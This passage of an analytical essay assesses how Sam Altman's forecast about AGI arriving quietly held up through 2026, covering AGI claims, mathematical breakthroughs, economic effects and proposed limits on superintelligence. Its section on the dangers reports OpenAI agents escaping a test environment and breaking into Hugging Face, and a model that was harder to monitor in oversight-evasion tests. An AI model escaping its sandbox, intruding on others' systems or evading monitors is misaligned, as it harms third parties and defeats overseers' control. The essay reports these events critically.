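Morrow paid more attention to Altman's assurance that researchers and governments would cope with superintelligence than to what AGI meant. Morrow wrote that researchers admit they do not understand precisely how AI systems work, and that Altman and other enthusiasts should explain what they mean by "we'll figure it out". Altman hoped deep learning would help, which Morrow compared to trusting ExxonMobil to solve the climate crisis. Morrow also found the industry's leaders "shockingly blasé" about the lack of regulation. These objections hold even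 if Altman is right that the danger will come well after AGI, because nobody might be prepared by then.

Heath, Morrow and Beebom quote no safety researchers responding to the remark. TIME came closest, by reporting it alongside two earlier warnings. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent systems, wrote on leaving the company in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The computer scientist Stuart Russell told TIME the same year that a system might pursue a reasonable goal, such as fixing climate change, by catastrophic means, such as eliminating humanity. Russell's concern bears on Altman's forecast. People can specify a goal badly for a system of any ability, and the damage grows with what the system can do, so there is no reason to expect the problem only once superintelligence arrives.

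Altman's defenders can point out that he has been fairly consistent about what the worst danger is. In a 2015 essay he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In the 2023 post, OpenAI likewise associated "grievous harm to the world" with a misaligned superintelligent AGI, meaning one whose goals differ from what people intended. In the Bloomberg interview Altman also expected "serious, or potentially serious, short-term issues" in cybersecurity and biology, so the DealBook remark looks like a careless summary of a more cautious view.

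Altman's defenders can also point out that he describes progress as a smooth curve, on which it would be odd for many dangers to appear on the day AGI arrives. That is a fair point about the "AGI moment", but it doesn't fully support his position. The line between AGI and superintelligence is just as arbitrary as the line before AGI, and on a continuous path the dangers grow before and after each line.

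How OpenAI defines AGI still matters because the company tied promises of caution to it. In 2023 it said that it was becoming more careful as its systems approached AGI and would treat the risks as if they were existential. The blogger Scott Alexander was skeptical at the time. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he imagined an oil company promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. A company can easily postpone keeping such a promise if it also decides when the threat has become real. OpenAI's charter also commits the company to helping other developers with safety instead of racing them during "late-stage AGI development", a stage that is already over if AGI has arrived, as Altman proposed in December 2025.

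## How well has the forecast held up in 2025 and 2026?

In an episode of the podcast *Invest Like The Best* released on 28 July 2026, Altman said AGI was very close, according to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese account of the interview. Seven months earlier, he had proposed that everyone agree AGI had already gone by. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had made it hard for him to name things a model couldn't do, but he said models still could not keep learning as they worked or carry out complicated physical tasks on their own. He admitted that people keep raising the standard for AGI, and thought that he and his colleagues of 2019 would have called the 2026 models AGI.

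### Has AGI arrived?

Other people at OpenAI went further. In a podcast on 4 August, Achiam and Jaffee (2026), in *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*, discussed whether AGI was already here. Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, believes that society may have entered an AGI era without fully recognizing it, and that the biggest changes may come gradually, which is very close to Altman's "whoosh". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Greg Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived", according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Huang was not a neutral judge, because Nvidia sells graphics chips and OpenAI had trained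 Astra on more than 100,000 of them.

Altman accepted the charter's definition of AGI when an interviewer raised it in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), but he called it "pedantic" to argue over whether the models meet it.

Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) found several skeptics outside the industry. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, was sure that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, objected that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge by. According to Latent Space, Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system adapts to unfamiliar problems. The foundation that runs the test called this meaningful progress but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

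Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI has come sooner than people expected. In September an unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and in November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. Both are among seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Altman told Fortune that he had not expected the Navier–Stokes result so soon. He later said in a December interview with a16z that hardly any expert in AI or mathematics had foreseen at the start of 2026 what models would do by the end of the year. This remark is from 凤凰网's Chinese translation of the interview, *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026).

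Astra's results on everyday computer work were good but less complete. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. Latent Space, which had early access to Astra and gave it practical jobs, considered it a fully capable AI engineer. Fried cautioned that it was not yet clear whether Astra could do such advanced work in the real world without critical errors.

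Mathematics suits AI unusually well. A proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can often check it, so a system can try many approaches and keep the one that works. A research report can't be checked that way, and much of the skill lies in knowing what matters. Most paid work is probably more like the report, and very few people prove theorems for a living, so AI's results in mathematics don't prove that it meets the charter's definition. Test scores don't settle the matter either. Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures one very specific part of intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI.

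Altman was therefore right that AI would advance faster than most people thought. People still dispute whether AGI has arrived. By the charter's definition, it probably has not, because much economically valuable work is physical and Altman agrees that models cannot yet do it.

### Did the world mostly go on as before?

The forecast seems to have held up in most of the economy, although the obvious figures are hard to interpret. Unemployment could stay low even if AI were changing who finds work, because a graduate who gives up looking and goes back to school does not count as unemployed.

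Any count of layoffs due to AI depends on what companies choose to say. Some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, while others replace people with AI and never mention it. Companies also rarely announce the jobs they decided not to create.

Productivity would be a better test, because it should rise when firms get more done with the same staff. Narayanan's estimate of a gain below one percentage point fits Altman's forecast, but it dates from an earlier stage of adoption. About 49% of American adults now use AI chatbots, according to it-daily's *Sam Altman on AI Transformation*, but the wider transition has lagged behind AI companies' original forecasts.

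AI sales are nevertheless growing very quickly. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the first part of 2026. Revenue is stronger evidence of use than a count of accounts because it means customers are willing to pay, but firms can spend heavily on a tool well before it changes how much they produce.

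A few fields have already changed a great deal. In the December interview that 凤凰网 translated, one of the hosts told Altman that mathematics professors had not expected AI to get so far, and that some were excited about what applied mathematics could now do with the new proofs. Programming has also changed inside OpenAI. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Altman described a day when Codex stopped working. He said the staff had not quite forgotten how to code, but the outage made people wonder what would happen if they had. These are anecdotes from people with a stake in the industry, so they are weak evidence of how far such changes have spread.

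Undergraduate enrollment in American computing programs fell by more than 12% in the fall of 2026, while overall undergraduate enrollment rose slightly, according to *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, October 2026). Over two years, computing programs lost 18% of their undergraduates and 27% of their graduate students. Press coverage links the decline to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs, but students choose degrees based on the job market they expect in four years, and they may be wrong. Still, these are large changes in how people plan their lives, and they would not show up in unemployment figures for years.

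Altman thinks the economy has been even slower to change than he expected. "I think I was wrong about a few things," he told the podcaster David Senra in August 2026, according to Gizmodo. He first cited the economy, which "just has so much inertia". According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, he had expected disruption soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, and now thought that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". He was responding to a prediction by Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, that every business would be up for grabs in 2026. Altman thought this was true of many software businesses but not all businesses.

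The admission supports the DealBook forecast, in which Altman gave inertia as the reason for a slow start. But he gave Senra a second explanation. He compared AI to smartphones before the iPhone, when most of the technology existed but nobody had found the right product, and called this "mostly a product failure". If a missing product is the obstacle, one company could remove it in a year, whereas habit would keep change slow. Altman's own behavior suggests habit matters a good deal, since he told Senra he still works through his inbox by hand although he has a better way to do it.

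### Did the dangers wait?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The break-in affected Altman more than any earlier safety incident, and he was surprised that more people were not shaken by it. Astra then became the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, which Fried explains means it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models over a safety problem.

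By autumn the trouble had spread well beyond the laboratories. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, CyberScoop, November 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, nearly eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month (*Double Trouble*, Nippon.com, November 2026). Many of these breaches probably involved AI, but nobody has established how many.

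The British agency added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Many attackers used cheap open models. This makes the attacks less frightening, but it counts heavily against Altman's claim, because serious harm did not require even the best available AI.

According to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is Near*, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of the cryptography that protects the internet. American security agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Eight technology companies nonetheless brought forward their move to new encryption to the first half of 2027, 凤凰网 reported.

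Altman's forecast was too reassuring, whether or not AGI has arrived. If it has not, as he said in July, the dangers came before it. If it has, he could say that these are the dangers he expected on the way to superintelligence, but they came within about a year, which leaves little of the quiet early period he described. He did say that "a lot of" the concerns, not all of them, would fail to arise at the AGI moment, so some could arise earlier, and nothing close to the worst case he feared has happened.

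### Is the continuation long?

The evidence is indirect, because nobody agrees on when the continuation started or what would end it, but researchers can measure whether progress is speeding up. In May 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's case about the risk from AI-accelerated research and found the evidence weak. Anthropic's case relied partly on a survey, which METR criticized for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. People are also poor at judging how much AI speeds them up.

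By the autumn, METR had access to Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

Counted from the DealBook interview, Altman's timetable of three thousand days ends in early 2033. If progress doubled in speed at the start of 2026 and stayed at that pace, the remaining seven years' worth would take about three and a half, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. Altman had already shortened his own estimate by September 2025, when he expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*).

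There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on that date. METR studied only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Models also probably improve fastest on well-specified tasks, because success is easy to check. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that a surge in the amount of code a company writes need not speed up its research equally. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, the other half still takes as long as before, so research at most doubles in speed.

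OpenAI's figures also point to faster progress. In November it published its record of how well its base models predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the models' errors had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, but nobody knows how much extra ability a given improvement in prediction brings. In a post that The Decoder quoted, OpenAI expected that AI systems working with its staff might do "a significant fraction" of its research by March 2028.

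How long the continuation lasts now also depends partly on what AI developers choose to do. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Amodei had earlier called for 60 days. If AI really has doubled the speed of research, a two-week wait won't slow progress much.

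### Is the larger disruption still to come?

Nobody can test this claim yet, since Altman placed the upheaval after a quiet period that may not be over. But his own expectations have changed. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he said in March 2026 that AI was upsetting the balance between labor and capital and that nobody knew what to do about it. By July he said he was "not a jobs doomer", because AI's abilities are so uneven that they complement people's skills, and because people like dealing with other people. In August he told Senra that inertia would make the transition "smoother and slower", which is hard to reconcile with his DealBook prediction that disruption would eventually be more intense than people expect.

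In December he added that AI would be "massively deflationary", and that GDP "may go down" while people's quality of life went up a lot. At DealBook he had expected things to grow faster. Both could be true if AI makes many services so cheap that people spend less on them while using more. But the economy could then look stagnant when measured by GDP, so GDP would no longer be a useful check on his forecast.

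### From "in the singularity" to limits on superintelligence

"We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said on the Relentless podcast in July 2026 (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The singularity usually means the point at which AI advances too fast for people to follow or predict. According to *奥尔特曼最新访谈：别指望AI开启每周4小时工作制* (茄子, 2026), Altman used the word more mildly, to mean an exponential curve with no single turning point. That fits the smooth path he described in 2024. Strangely, though, in the same week he placed the singularity in the present and AGI in the near future. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, doubted that the singularity had come, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still pursuing a task people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down.

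By September his tone was darker. He told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that progress in alignment and safety would now set the pace of development, though he also said that things had gone better than people expected. But in early October he argued that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). On 18 November he returned to the DealBook stage, this time with Brockman, and called handing control to AI a "terrible idea" (EconoTimes, 2026, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*). Brockman said there that after the Hugging Face incident OpenAI had temporarily moved a quarter of the engineers who work on its production systems to safety (InternetUA, 2026, *Небезпечна ідея. Сем Альтман виступив проти передавання контролю над майбутнім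 штучному інтелекту*).

On 30 November Altman and Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI proposed measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. It did not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not. It said it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered human control.

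The proposal fits what Altman said in 2024 about where the worst danger lies and the need for governments to coordinate, but not his confidence that researchers would find a way to avoid that danger. In the a16z interview released on 6 December, he put humanity "on the eve of the singularity", a step back from what he said in July, and talked about letting AI improve itself without restraint. Sanders quotes him as saying that his confidence that "nothing goes wrong for people" if that happened was "not super-high". He called himself a natural accelerationist and found the conclusion hard to accept.

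He also seems to have lost some faith in iterative deployment, the one method he offered Sorkin in 2024. The hosts asked about Amodei's idea that laboratories should release a model to the public before using it to develop the next. Altman agreed that letting people use and test models helps, but he thought shared limits on the speed and extent of self-improvement mattered more.
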